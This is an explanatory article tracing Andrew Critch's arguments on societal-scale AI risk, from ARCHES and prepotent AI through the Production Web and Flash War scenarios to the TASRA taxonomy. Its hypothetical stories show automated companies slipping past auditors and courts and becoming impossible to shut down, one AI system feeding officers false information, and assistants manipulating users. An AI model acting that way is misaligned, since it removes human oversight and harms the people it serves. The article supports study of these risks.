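# Andrew Critch on societal-scale AI risk: from "AI existential safety" (2020) to RAAPs (2021) and TASRA (2023)

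## 2020: why Critch separated existential safety from alignment

Andrew Critch is a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), an AI safety group at the University of California, Berkeley. He works on existential risk from AI, the risk that AI leads to human extinction or something as bad. Most technical work on that risk has gone into alignment, which means getting an AI system to do what a particular person or institution wants. Since 2020 Critch has argued that even successful alignment work may not keep humanity alive, because much of the danger comes from interactions among many people and many AI systems. He developed the argument further in a 2021 blog post, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, and in a 2023 paper with the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell. Both build on two texts from 2020.

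According to MATS's profile *Andrew Critch*, Critch has a doctorate in algebraic geometry and has worked as an algorithmic trader at Jane Street Capital and as a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety organization. In June 2020 Critch and Krueger (2020) examined twenty-nine technical research directions in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, asking how each might help or harm humanity's chances of survival. (David Krueger was then at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal.) That November, in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, Critch (2020) scored ten established research areas on the same question and wrote more bluntly about alignment.

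### Three terms

By AI existential safety Critch means preventing AI technology from posing risks to humanity as morally significant as human extinction, or more so. AI safety is the wider business of getting AI systems to avoid risks of any size, including the risk that a self-driving car hits someone. AI alignment means getting an AI system to try, or to succeed, to do what a human person or institution wants. (With "try" the goal is intent alignment; with "succeed" it is impact alignment.)

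Researchers on blogs such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum often treated "AI existential safety" and "AI alignment" as near-synonyms. Critch thought this was a mistake, at least for people choosing what technical work to do. He compared the two to knives and forks, which are both important at dinner but can't be used in place of each other. His main worry was that using one word for both goals would hide ways that solving alignment might create new existential threats.

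Some people use "alignment" more broadly, for making sure that AI technology as a whole serves human values. In that sense, saying that alignment might not save humanity sounds like a contradiction. Critch set the broad sense aside because, he said, "AI governance" already covered it and AI researchers had settled on the narrow one. He traced the narrow sense to a 2002 paper by Daniel Shapiro and Ross Shachter on aligning a software agent with its user. As far as he knew, the paper had nothing to do with extinction.

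### Who delegates to what

Critch and Krueger had already avoided the word "alignment" for a related reason. One can say roughly what it means for one system to be aligned with one person. Once several people want different things, the meaning blurs. With several systems it is also unclear whether each must suit its own user or whether the whole collection must suit everybody. So they wrote about delegation, and counted the parties, always putting the humans first:

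- **Single/single:** one human stakeholder relies on one AI system. A traveler asks an assistant program to book a flight.
- **Single/multi:** one stakeholder relies on several systems. A delivery firm runs a fleet of robots. (An institution counts as one stakeholder if it is organized enough to act like one person.)
- **Multi/single:** several stakeholders rely on one system. Neighboring towns share a program that distributes their electricity.
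- **Multi/multi:** several stakeholders rely on several systems. Two self-driving cars meet at a junction, each with its own passenger to please.

With a few thousand more cars, the last example could produce a traffic jam, even though every car is doing what its passenger asked. Most of the research that people called "AI safety" in 2020 was about cases like the flight-booking example.

### Prepotent AI

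Critch and Krueger proposed prepotent AI as the threshold for the catastrophe they had in mind. They defined it as AI technology that would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, including through the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and that no group of living humans could stop or reverse once it was deployed. Such technology does not have to outthink people at everything, but it must be unstoppable even if every human agreed that it should stop. Technology whose effects people could redirect but not stop would still meet this condition.

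Several different abilities might be enough to make a system prepotent. It might do science and engineering better than the world's experts combined, talk nations into handing over their resources, or copy itself too fast for anyone to intervene. A virus can kill a large animal without being cleverer than the animal; it only has to get past the immune system. In its announcement of the report (*Andrew Critch and David Krueger publish "AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)"*, 2020), CHAI accordingly described prepotence as weaker than superintelligence and likely to arrive earlier.

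Critch and Krueger offer what they call the human fragility argument for why an unstoppable transformation would be fatal. People need a narrow range of air pressure, temperature, oxygen, water and food, whereas machines already work on the seabed and on Mars. Most large changes to the planet would therefore be bad for humans and tolerable for machines, and changes that nobody can stop can accumulate. The argument is strongest for a system that nobody has tried to make safe. Critch and Krueger compare such a system to a planet picked at random, which would almost certainly be uninhabitable. Real developers would not pick at random, and Critch and Krueger grant that coordinated effort would lower the risk, but they leave open how much effort would be enough.

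ARCHES defines an "AI system" as any collection of one or more automated decision-making units, whether or not the units cooperate and whoever built them. A group of systems can therefore be prepotent even if no member of it is. One possible case it mentions is an economy of autonomous corporations that no longer needs to trade with humans.

### How one user becomes many

Suppose a team solves the single/single problem and builds a powerful system that faithfully serves one user. Critch and Krueger doubt that the situation would stay that simple, and they describe how it would change.

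Outsiders who see what the system can do want to own it, or at least share control of it. The creators may also disagree among themselves, since they may not have agreed on what to do with the system when they were unsure it would work, and its success raises the stakes. Either way, the system then has several stakeholders. The creators can also make money by selling copies of the system, and other research groups that have seen it work have commercial and intellectual reasons to build their own. As a result, many people come to rely on many systems without anyone having planned it.

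The multiplicity thesis is only that incentives to multiply the users and the systems will likely exist soon after effective single/single delegation to a powerful system becomes possible. Someone could still resist those incentives. In November Critch went further and predicted that companies would sell such capabilities widely, because selling brings in money and information, while hoarding looks antisocial and annoys politicians. He called the result an "alignment revolution", a world full of powerful systems, each alignable by its own user. He also said that he might be wrong, and welcomed work on the case where the capabilities stay with a few actors.

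Critch and Krueger point out that if researchers understand single/single delegation well but multi/multi delegation poorly, a breakthrough in the former leads companies to release systems whose effects on one another nobody has studied. Better research then makes deployment worse, because systems designed for single/single delegation end up operating in a multi/multi world. Societies usually learn from the harm that premature releases cause, but they can't do so if the harm is extinction.

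People might cope anyway. For the optimistic view, Critch and Krueger cite the Montreal Protocol, the treaty banning the production of chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which countries signed in 1987, only fourteen years after scientists discovered the damage. They also cite the internet's basic protocols, which the Internet Engineering Task Force, a community with no formal hierarchy, has managed by "rough consensus and running code." For the pessimistic view, they cite the First World War, in which generals met machine guns and mustard gas with tactics from an earlier age, and the fast algorithmic trading behind the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010. They also ask readers to imagine that ten years from now half of all humans can think a thousand times faster than today. Science and diplomacy might advance much faster, but pollution and attempts to seize power might also increase.

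We can't tell from these cases which way AI would go. Fourteen years was quick for a treaty but would be slow for a product that rivals can copy in one or two. Critch and Krueger offer a value judgment, which they call multi/multi preparedness, rather than a prediction. They think it is wise to think in technical detail about the problems of multi/multi delegation, and about possible solutions, before the world is unstable enough to need those solutions. They remark that pessimism is most useful when it leads people to prevent the outcome they feared.

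### The case against relying on alignment

In the November post, Critch turned this precaution into a criticism. He wrote that progress in alignment usually concerns single/single interactions, and that such progress is inadequate for existential safety. He said this concern was around half of his motivation for writing the post.

Critch saw a parallel with the AI field's recent past, when most researchers had treated new capabilities as stepping stones toward safe and useful products and realized late that safety needed work of its own. He thought alignment researchers were now treating single/single alignment as a stepping stone toward a safe society, and might be just as late to realize that a safe society also needed separate work.

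He also made the stronger claim that contributions to alignment are "generally unhelpful" to existential safety. He argued that systems that obey their users are easier to sell, so progress in alignment speeds the deployment of powerful systems and leaves less time to negotiate treaties about them. This is slightly at odds with ARCHES, where Critch and Krueger call alignment the first and simplest prerequisite for bringing highly intelligent AI into society. The two positions are compatible if the later one is about the value of an additional contribution to a field that industry will fund anyway.

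The effect of better research depends on how companies decide when to release a product. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, raised this in the comments on Critch's post while discussing research on making AI reliable in unfamiliar conditions. If companies release a system as soon as it reaches a fixed level of reliability, better research only makes the release happen sooner. If they weigh reliability against other qualities, better research also gives the public more reliable systems. Critch replied that reliability dominates the decision in real-world technology, and that he treats it as roughly the only factor, though neither man offered data.

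### Scores and governance demands

The post's scores show where he would rather have seen the effort go. Critch called them "entirely subjective," and said that he had deferred to other researchers essentially not at all. Six of the ten areas give the pattern. (He writes "zero" where an area's simplest application involves no human stakeholder.)

| Research area | Simplest setting | Helpfulness to existential safety | Neglect in 2020 |
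|---|---|---|---|
| Preference learning | Single/single | 1/10 | 1/10 |
| Robustness to unfamiliar conditions | Zero/single | 1/10 | 3/10 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | Zero/multi | 2/10 | 4/10 |
| Computational social choice | Multi/single | 7/10 | 5/10 |
| Interpretability | Single/single | 8/10 | 6/10 |
| Accountability in machine learning | Multi/multi | 8/10 | 7/10 |

Preference learning, which teaches systems what people want, scores badly because Critch expected companies to use it mainly to model consumers well enough to sell them things. Multi-agent reinforcement learning, which trains several systems to interact, also scores badly. He thought its likeliest use was to help companies deploy fleets of fast-moving machines, and that machines good at cooperating with each other might gradually leave humans out. Computational social choice, the study of algorithms for group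 decisions, does much better because in his "alignment revolution" events would move too quickly for humans to monitor, and algorithms would have to hold other algorithms to account.

Interpretability, the effort to make a system's reasoning understandable to humans, is the exception. Critch gives this single/single area 8/10, partly because rival companies and nations may find it easier to make agreements if they can see into each other's systems. He was asking who would use an area's results and for what, so the number of parties it studies does not settle its score.

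The high-scoring research areas all help with what Critch considered the most important service a computer scientist could perform for existential safety, which was anticipating, legitimizing and fulfilling "governance demands." By this he meant social and political pressure for AI technology to have, or to avoid, some effect on society as a whole, such as demands that it be fair or that it not lead to human extinction. Legislators rarely require what looks impossible. A large company can plausibly dismiss a demand as unreasonable if the necessary algorithms are ten years of research away, but less easily if they are one year away or already published. Critch therefore wanted researchers to guess which demands would come up over the next ten to thirty years and to start on solutions early, without exaggerating how complete the solutions were.

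Daniel Filan, another AI researcher, objected in the comments on Critch's post that many demands for governance are unjust or ineffective. Established firms, for instance, sometimes capture their regulators and use the rules against newcomers. He wanted researchers to legitimize only the demands that deserve it. That seems right, and it requires researchers to make a political judgment that they can't leave to an algorithm.

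### A million operations

Critch also gave a piece of arithmetic to show how high the standard is when a whole society uses a technology. Take some operation that will happen at least a million times: a person hands a task to an AI system, a company deploys a system in a new setting, one system upgrades another. Suppose that the operation must never, on any occasion, lead to extinction. If each instance is safe with probability *p*, then all of them are safe with probability *p* multiplied by itself a million times. To be just 55% sure of the whole series, we need

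*p*^1,000,000 = 0.55, so *p* ≈ 0.9999994.

Each operation must be about 99.99994% safe, or roughly six failures in ten million. If the chance of failure rises to one in a million, our confidence in the whole series drops to about 37%.

The required figure is the average confidence needed in each operation, given that the earlier ones went well. Copies of one system tend to succeed or fail together, so a long run of safe uses can justify a good deal of trust in the next. Critch replies that a thousand safe uses in a controlled setting are weak evidence about a million uses in a world that keeps changing, partly because of the systems themselves. The calculation shows why he cared about small risks in ordinary transactions, where most people would look for one dramatic failure. It doesn't specifically support his side of the argument, since the same standard would apply if the only danger were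 individual systems that disobey their users.

The November post did not describe how humanity might go extinct. In the comments, Christiano asked what Critch saw as the biggest risks if people simply used aligned systems within existing firms, markets and governments. Critch conceded the gap when he introduced his next post, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. He wrote that the earlier post had stressed the value of thinking about many stakeholders and many agents, "but without concrete extinction scenarios."

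## 2021: processes that could end in extinction whoever carries them out

Critch published those scenarios on March 31, 2021. In each of them, humanity dies out because of AI technology, but no single person, company or machine is the cause. The scenarios are multipolar, meaning that several powerful actors have advanced AI. Thomas Krendl Gilbert gave comments and helped shape the post's main concept, the robust agent-agnostic process (RAAP), which tends to reach the same result whichever agents carry out its steps.

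### A walk to a restaurant

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* uses the everyday example of a group of people walking to a restaurant. The walk is robust because if something distracts one person, the others keep going and that person hurries to catch up. It is also agent-agnostic because whoever is in front tends to choose the route, and the people in front may change several times on the way.

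A process can be robust without being agent-agnostic, and vice versa. A lone hiker who always finds her way back to the trail is on a robust walk, but the walk depends on her and ends if she goes home. A relay team's run is agent-agnostic if the runners can go in any order, but it isn't robust if one dropped baton can lose the race.

If you want one member of the group not to go to the restaurant, it may be easier to persuade everyone to eat elsewhere than to persuade that person to drop out. Critch suspects the same is true of some processes leading to extinction. Aligning or shutting down a particular AI system or company may not be enough to stop them, and may even be harder than changing how society is organized.

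For readers who want to think of a RAAP as an agent in its own right, Critch gives an informal definition. Call the larger agent *A*, and call the agents that it runs on its hosts. Then *A* is a RAAP if it meets two conditions:

- The boundary between *A* and its surroundings cuts across the boundaries of the hosts.
- *A* tends to keep working if somebody interferes with the part of it that one host carries out.

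On the walk, *A* would include each person's steering and keeping up, but not their thoughts about work. Critch thinks this version might suggest research ideas, but he advises against reading his post that way, because treating RAAPs as agents confuses more than it helps. He wants people to look for causes other than the usual characters in stories about the future, and adding another character would defeat that purpose.

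Gilbert, commenting as tkgilbert, explained "agent-agnostic" in terms of roles. In some markets, the roles of producer and consumer explain the major decisions better than facts about particular firms. One would then ask whether there are monopolies or unions, and whether industry is likely to capture its regulators. Gilbert thought multipolar failure was most likely to come about through particular kinds of market failure, which might require new grounds for antitrust action against AI firms.

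### The Production Web

Critch's main story begins when researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Competing technology companies turn it into "management assistants," programs that read a company's accounts and messages and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can direct their staff and settle conflicts for them. Companies that don't use it fall behind, so nearly every industry adopts it.

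The most automated companies negotiate and close deals fastest, and over time those in construction, materials, real estate and utilities form a small economy. Robotic manufacturers that can build almost anything join them, and together they can operate without input from outside companies. One of them extends the management software to engineering, including upgrades to the software itself. Within a few years, machines replace the human workers at most of these companies, who leave with generous retirement packages.

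Meanwhile, the people who might intervene become less able to control the companies. Human-run banks are too slow, so the companies switch to digital currencies, and auditors can no longer trace their transactions. Courts can't do much because antitrust law focuses on harm to consumers, who are benefiting from plentiful cheap goods. Each company is roughly maximizing production in its industry, but its real objectives lie in a large, opaque network of parameters left over from the software's early days. Even the boards of directors can't tell whether the companies are serving humanity or just appeasing it.

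Eventually everyone can see that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival. By then people depend on the companies' facilities for their basic needs, and the facilities are too widespread and well defended for anyone to shut down. The companies, which no longer need to keep humans happy, gradually use up or ruin the farmland, water and oxygen that humans need and machines don't. This part of the story illustrates the human fragility argument from ARCHES.

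Critch then retells the story with different actors. In the last version, they are decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs), which make deals and collect profits under rules written in software.

| | 1a | 1b | 1c | 1d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Automated first** | Management | Software engineering | Management | Bargaining, by DAOs |
| **Banking** | Companies abandon banks for digital currencies | As in 1a | Some banks automate themselves | DAOs use a digital currency from the first day |
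| **Why governments don't stop it** | They can't follow the transactions | As in 1a | Countries with looser rules prosper, and a shutdown would mean civil war | The public is delighted, and events move too fast |
| **Pace** | Years | Years | Years | About two years |
| **Ending** | Extinction | Extinction | Extinction | Extinction |

In version 1d, the most detailed, a company releases free bargaining software to promote its currency, and by day 60 dozens of DAOs are using it. By the end of the first year the DAOs are building 100,000 free houses a day, and homeowners who might object to falling prices get free cars and yachts. In the second year three DAOs start covering the Earth with factories, each of which produces five more factories a day until its resources run out. At that rate, a single factory would become nearly ten million in ten days, even if every factory lasted only one day.

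Critch takes no position on how fast such a story could unfold. He tells fast stories partly because machines make most of the decisions in them, so computer scientists can specify exactly what happens. They can then ask what changes if slower humans carry out some of the steps.

Critch's argument rests on the fact that every version of the story ends the same way. In many disaster stories, a different choice by one character would have saved everyone, so we learn whom to stop. Here, if somebody prevents the automation of management, the automation of engineering leads to the same outcome. If the banks keep up, they do it by automating, which makes them part of the production web. It doesn't matter when or how banks and governments fall behind, as long as they eventually do. A safeguard for one company or one kind of software could therefore work perfectly and still not change the outcome.

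### Earlier versions of the story

ARCHES already contained much of this. Critch and Krueger had listed the "economic displacement of humans" (Type 2b in their catalog) among the social conditions that make catastrophe more likely. Such displacement leaves most people without the economic power to bid for humanity's survival. Idealists might set up autonomous corporations to make finance or supply chains more transparent, and similar corporations might later take up mining and forestry. If they could sustain and expand an economy without humans, people would lose their leverage as trading partners.

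Nobody would be responsible for deploying such an economy as a whole, so coordinated safety measures might be missing. Critch and Krueger allowed for an escape in which the leading corporations might coordinate to give humans something like social assistance and environmental protection, whether or not humans still produced anything of value. The 2021 post adds an account of what keeps the process heading toward the same outcome, along with the retellings, which are meant to show how little that outcome depends on who does what.

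Critch also credits the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, who imagined a battery company in *Ascended Economy?* (2016). The company replaces its inventor with an algorithm, its workers with robots and its chief executive with software. Each replacement makes sense as a way to increase profits. An automated fund buys the company, whose batteries end up in trucks that carry raw materials for other automated companies. Alexander also imagined two companies that could trade with each other forever without a human customer, one making mining robots out of steel and the other using mining robots to produce steel.

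Alexander himself thought a closed loop should form only by accident, because the first companies have to sell to humans and later companies sell to those companies. He also expected superintelligence to arrive before such an economy had time to grow. Critch partly answers the first doubt by arguing that companies drop human partners one deal at a time because humans are slow. That explains why automated companies would stop buying from human-run firms, but it is less clear why they would stop producing for human customers and owners who still have money.

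Critch's friends noticed a resemblance to an older Alexander essay, *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). In a passage that *Notes From Moloch* excerpts, Alexander asks who perpetuates a system that everyone hates, and borrows his answer, the ancient demon Moloch, from the poet Allen Ginsberg. His point is that giving the system a name and a will makes it obvious that the system has no will. Critch makes the same point without the demon and tries to explain what perpetuates such systems.

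### Competition as a control loop

If a process is robust, Critch reasons, there is probably a control loop that keeps it going. A thermostat is a simple control loop: it brings a room back to the same temperature whichever window you open. In the Production Web the loop is competitive pressure. A company that keeps its human managers is slower and more expensive, so it loses business to companies that don't, and the economy as a whole continues to automate. Somebody who identifies the loop can predict that machines will replace people without knowing which jobs will go first. (Critch wondered whether "resilient" would be a better word than "robust" for a process that recovers in this way.)

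Critch summarizes the origin of such processes as "mechanisms cause fields, and fields cause RAAPs." A mechanism is a set of rules for how people or organizations interact. A field, a term from sociology, is a social arena in which the surrounding structure explains people's wants and actions better than free choice or chance does. In the Production Web, we could say that the mechanism includes antitrust law and the payment system, the field is a market in which every company has to match its rivals' speed, and the RAAP is the steady removal of humans from production. If this is right, preventing harmful RAAPs is a problem of mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies which rules will lead self-interested parties to a desired result.

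Critch offers two explanations for the extinction in his Production Web scenario. In the agent-focused explanation, many agents destroy humanity through their combined behavior, with each playing a significant role but none primarily responsible. The remedy is to make sure that all the agents strongly prefer that humans not be marginalized or killed. In the agent-agnostic explanation, competitive pressure to produce gradually excludes humans from control of the world and then from existence. The remedy is to reduce that pressure to a tolerable level and introduce more cooperative ways of interacting.

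Critch calls the two explanations complementary, like chemistry and biology as descriptions of the human body, and says both remedies are valuable and arguably necessary. Several readers replied that the machines in his stories were simply misaligned with their owners, so the first remedy would be enough. The second remedy is much vaguer. Critch admits that somebody still has to work out what a "tolerable level" of competition is in each industry, and what evidence would convince the people in it that a new arrangement was more cooperative.

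Critch gives one concrete example. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) proposed that governments decide what outcomes regulation must achieve and license private regulators to achieve them. AI companies would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator, and the regulators would compete for their business. A later version of the proposal, *Regulatory Markets* (2023), explains that regulators need not end up competing to be the most lenient, because each must show that its approach achieves the government's outcomes to keep its license.

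Critch endorsed the idea as an attempt to create a RAAP that protects society. If one regulator failed, another could take over its customers, so safety would not depend on any single one. But the arrangement depends on governments keeping their rules strict, and in version 1c they loosen them to attract business. Clark and Hadfield warn that nations may delay or give up regulation to stay competitive, and they want regulatory markets to operate internationally. They also discuss the credit rating agencies' part in the 2008 financial crisis as an example of how private oversight can fail.

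### Flash War

Military deterrence, like economic competition, can be a process of this kind. In Critch's Flash War, two countries each build an AI system to monitor the other's weapons, hoping to deter an attack. In the first version, the systems automatically retaliate with full force if they detect an attack. One system malfunctions, and the resulting war kills everyone. In the second version, human officers watch the screens, under public instructions to retaliate with full force. One system gives its officers false information, and the resulting war also kills everyone.

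The two versions are equivalent only if the officers obey. A person might distrust the screen and wait, which the automatic system in the story can't do. Still, the instructions are public because each country wants the other to believe its threat, and the threat would be less believable if officers felt free to ignore orders.

We could call both wars accidents, and Critch agrees that more reliable detectors would make them less likely. But a false alarm kills everyone only because each country has promised to answer an attack with annihilation, and better detectors don't change that promise. Even if the chance of a false alarm were one in a thousand each year, the chance of at least one in a century would be nearly 10%. The countries could also make an alarm less likely to lead to war by reducing their distrust and agreeing on ways to de-escalate.

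Critch takes this view of accidents partly from Zwetsloot and Dafoe's *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019). They argued that people usually sort AI risks into misuse and accidents, and so look only at the last step before the harm. They proposed adding "structural" risk, which comes from the incentives and environment that people act in. They wrote that changing one agent's behavior would often leave the level of risk basically the same, and that after an avalanche it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than what set it off.

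Their best example is a real accident from 2018, in which an Uber self-driving car killed someone. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had turned off the emergency brake, a problem that a better vision system would not have fixed. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars, and they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive.

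A 2022 post, *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, treats structural risk and RAAPs as essentially the same idea. The two differ mostly in emphasis. Critch thought Zwetsloot and Dafoe had paid too little attention to the control loops that make a bad structure last.

He found another precedent in the work of the sociologist Charles Perrow. In *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (2018), the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich recounts Perrow's argument, made after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, that catastrophic accidents are unavoidable in systems with enough complexity and feedback loops. Perrow was especially worried about "tightly coupled" systems, in which a failure in one part quickly spreads to others. Critch adds that building such a system is itself a RAAP, because tight couplings often cause problems that people fix with more tight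 couplings.

Dietterich was more hopeful than Perrow. He drew on studies of organizations that run nuclear power plants, aircraft carriers and electrical grids with few accidents. In these organizations, anyone can raise an alarm and halt operations, so safety doesn't depend on one especially alert person. Critch counts such practices among beneficial agent-agnostic processes.

But the habits take time, and Dietterich warned against using AI where people don't have that time. When police in South Wales used face recognition at fifteen public events, it led them to 234 people with outstanding warrants and gave 2,451 false alarms. Staff with careful procedures might cope with that error rate, but an officer with a body camera, facing someone who may be armed, could not. The officers in the Flash War are in a similar position.

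### How much the stories prove

Retelling a story with different actors can show that its ending is robust within the story, but not that the ending is likely. Critch chose which details to vary, and in every version of the Production Web he kept the assumptions that matter most: faster production wins, human institutions fall behind, and the companies' objectives leave out human survival. No version has several large countries agreeing on strict rules and keeping to them. The four versions therefore aren't four separate pieces of evidence. A process can also be robust to one disturbance and fragile to another. The group in the street, for example, will wait for a straggler but will go somewhere else if the restaurant is closed.

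Critch says that readers who find the stories easy to imagine probably do so because the market forces in them seem realistic. That may be so, but people can easily imagine unlikely things. He concludes, more modestly, that at least a few harmful RAAPs could threaten humanity's existence as AI improves, and that researchers who worry about extinction should study them.

Critch suggests starting with multi-agent reinforcement learning, where researchers already see alliances and tragedies of the commons emerge among learning programs. This advice is consistent with the low score he gave the field four months earlier, because researchers can learn about a danger from a field even if most of its work adds to that danger. They could replace some agents with others and check whether the outcome stays the same, although only in a simulated world whose rules they had chosen.

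Adam Shimi objected to the assumption that faster production wins. In a review written when LessWrong's users looked back at the posts of 2021, and included in *Highlights and Prizes from the 2021 Review Phase*, he called Critch's post one of the most important ever written on AI doom scenarios. He had everyone he mentored study it, but he found some of its assumptions unconvincing. When another user asked which ones, he pointed to efficiency. He said that in almost all of the stories, a large part of the economy can always make the most efficient change, and always does. He argued that real companies, especially big ones, can stay inefficient for a long time, and that customers may turn against a company that automates too much. He expected that more work on the scenarios could deal with most of these problems.

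Critch had already addressed a little of this. The free houses and yachts in version 1d are there to prevent a backlash. He also cited policy research by Hunt (2020), which stressed that competition works differently across industries and that there have been races to the top on safety as well as races to the bottom. But if many companies can ignore competitive pressure for decades, the control loop is weaker than the stories require, and governments have much longer to act than in any of the four versions.

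## 2023: sorting societal-scale risks by who is accountable

Two years later, Critch retold the Production Web in *TASRA* ("Taxonomy and Analysis of Societal-Scale Risks from AI"), a paper meant to persuade people beyond the AI safety blogs. Critch and Russell (2023) set out to classify every way that AI could harm a whole society, and sorted the harms by who is accountable for them.

A few weeks earlier, leading scientists and executives had signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement did not explain how AI might cause extinction. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Ng then called for more concrete accounts of the risks. When Critch announced the paper, he gave their exchange as part of his reason for writing it. He told Alignment Forum readers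 that they would already know many of the paper's ideas. He said he hoped to convince everyone else that logically exhaustive arguments are a good way to find risks.

Most earlier papers on extinction had looked at a single misaligned system. In a 2019 book, Russell had modeled humanity and its machines as one human and one machine. He and Critch wrote that this model was not enough. They also widened the subject from extinction to societal-scale harm, which includes harm to individuals or groups if it is widespread enough. Misinformation and racism count, partly because they weaken a civilization's ability to survive.

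### Five questions

Safety engineers use fault trees to check that they haven't overlooked a way for something to fail. They put the failure at the top and divide it with questions, such as whether a certain part is working. If the answers to each question leave no case out, the endpoints together cover every possible failure. At the top of their own tree, Critch and Russell put AI technology causing harm at a societal scale. They then ask, in order:

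1. Is there a unified group, such as a company, military, or social movement, that is primarily accountable for creating the technology? If not, the harm is Type 1, diffusion of responsibility.
2. Do the creators expect it to have a major impact on society? If not, it is Type 2, "bigger than expected."
3. Do the creators expect it to pose a substantial risk to society? If not, it is Type 3, "worse than expected."
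4. Do the creators intend for the AI to harm anyone? If not, it is Type 4, willful indifference.
5. Are the creators primarily state actors? If not, it is Type 5, criminal weaponization. If so, it is Type 6, state weaponization.

Critch and Russell sort harms by accountability because it bears on where to look for new risks and which policies might work. They point out that sorting harms by whether the day of the month is a prime number would also be exhaustive, but it would teach you nothing. Their tree classifies harms by whose actions led to them, whether those people formed a unified group, and whether they acted deliberately.

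In a 2015 taxonomy, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy had also separated intended harm from mistakes, but he assumed that a system's creators share an intention. When several systems with different objectives interact, there may be no "creator's intent."

### When nobody in particular is accountable

The paper's real-world example of diffuse responsibility is the 2010 flash crash. Trading algorithms from many companies interacted in a way that took more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes. People reversed the damage afterward, but Critch and Russell warn that this may not always be possible as AI becomes more powerful and widespread.

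In the TASRA story "Self-Fulfilling Pessimism," scientists release a free program that answers questions about people from public and purchasable data. Employers use it to predict whether an applicant is likely to be arrested within a year. Innocent people who resemble past offenders can't find work, and some of them start stealing to meet basic needs. The police use the same program, which directs them toward the unemployed, and news of the arrests makes its predictions about the people arrested more pessimistic. Courts try to ban the program but struggle to build a case against the use of public information. The scientists, the employers and the police each had an ordinary reason for their actions.

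In that story, part of humanity is harmed. TASRA suggests that the same could happen to everyone, and offers some comparisons. Algae live and grow without human help and sometimes poison swimmers as a side effect. Humans built the oil industry and now find it hard to regulate. Some ants that feed on acacia trees lose the ability to digest anything else, and end up guarding the trees. These comparisons make the danger easier to picture, but they don't show that it is likely. Oil companies, for instance, still need human customers, whereas the companies in the Production Web eventually don't.

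Critch and Russell changed both the companies' goals in the Production Web and how the companies acquire them. In the 2021 version, each company roughly maximized production in its industry. In the 2023 version, the companies pursue an "amorphous combination" of profitability, size, market share and social status, which their software learned by imitating human business leaders. The companies can therefore end up with a bad goal without anyone writing one down.

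The ending is also less certain than in 2021, which makes the claim easier to defend. All four 2021 versions ended in extinction, but in the 2023 version people still have to decide when and how to physically stop the companies. In the best case they manage a shutdown, but it causes decades of economic dislocation and deprivation, and possibly famine. In the worst case they fight a war against the automated companies, or die out before they can organize a defense.

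The paper also separates two competitive pressures that the earlier story had combined, the pressure to automate internally and the pressure to trade with other automated companies. The pressure to trade links these companies into a closed loop.

### Food inspectors for algorithms

For a remedy, Critch and Russell look to food regulation. Nobody can taste the small amount of lead in one meal, but lead builds up in the body and damages mental health, and if enough people are affected, the institutions that depend on them can break down. Customers can't protect themselves from this, so the US Food and Drug Administration tests and classifies products for them. When the paper came out, the United States had no comparable agency for algorithms. Critch and Russell divide the work of building one into three problems:

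- The regulatory problem is to regulate algorithms, and their interactions with people, as governments now regulate food and drugs.
- The oversight problem is to set up one or more institutions that watch the worldwide behavior of algorithms and keep checking whether humanity can still shut them down or redirect them.
- The technical problem is to found a discipline that can describe and classify the social settings in which algorithms operate, drawing on control theory, operations research, economics, law and political theory.

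One modest first step could be for companies to report their use of computing power as they already report their use of money. The paper quotes thresholds that Jason Matheny, head of the research organization RAND, had suggested to the Senate that April, such as clusters of more than 1,000 AI chips or models with more than 100 billion parameters. Another step could be for regulators to adapt UML, a language that engineers use to diagram computer systems, to record what an algorithm does and which people it deals with.

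Oversight is much harder. Auditing companies one at a time would miss harm that comes from their interactions, so somebody would need a global view of computing and communications. In *TASRA*, Critch and Russell leave open whether that should be the public, government agencies, an international organization or a professional body. They also warn that if only some places adopt rules, harmful algorithms may run elsewhere. An overseer would have to start early, while companies still leave records that humans can read.

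### When one group is accountable

An AI product can have a bigger effect than its makers expected simply because it becomes popular. In one story, a company tests an advice chatbot for six months, and almost no one regrets using it. Then more than half of people in their twenties start using it, and it tells whole groups of friends to get some distance from whatever is stressing them. Each might have ignored the advice alone, but together they quit their jobs and drop out of school. Critch and Russell want AI systems to predict and limit their own impact, taking into account how many copies are running. A bot can send one person to Central Park for a pleasant lunchtime walk, but the park would be terribly crowded if a million copies did the same.

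Other products are meant to change society but end up harming it. In one of the paper's examples, an email assistant learns from whether users send the replies it suggests. Users send more of these replies when the assistant makes them nervous about offending someone, so it gradually teaches a large part of the population to distrust one another. The company should have measured the assistant's benefit instead of how much people used it.

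One partial remedy is the assistance game, a way of training a system to serve a person's preferences while it remains uncertain what they are. Such a system has less reason to deceive the user, because deception would make its evidence about what the user wants less reliable. But designers can still specify the game wrongly, and its simplest form doesn't account for technology that changes the user's preferences.

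The discussion of this remedy also covers multi/multi delegation, but in only three sentences, although Critch had been urging researchers to study it since 2020. Critch and Russell say that many AI systems, or teams of humans and AI, can end up in a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each side undoes the others' efforts by pursuing its own. They say we will need a good formalism for serving many stakeholders with many systems, but they don't offer one. It is also odd to place this problem under "worse than expected", which assumes one accountable creator, when a Prisoner's Dilemma needs at least two parties.

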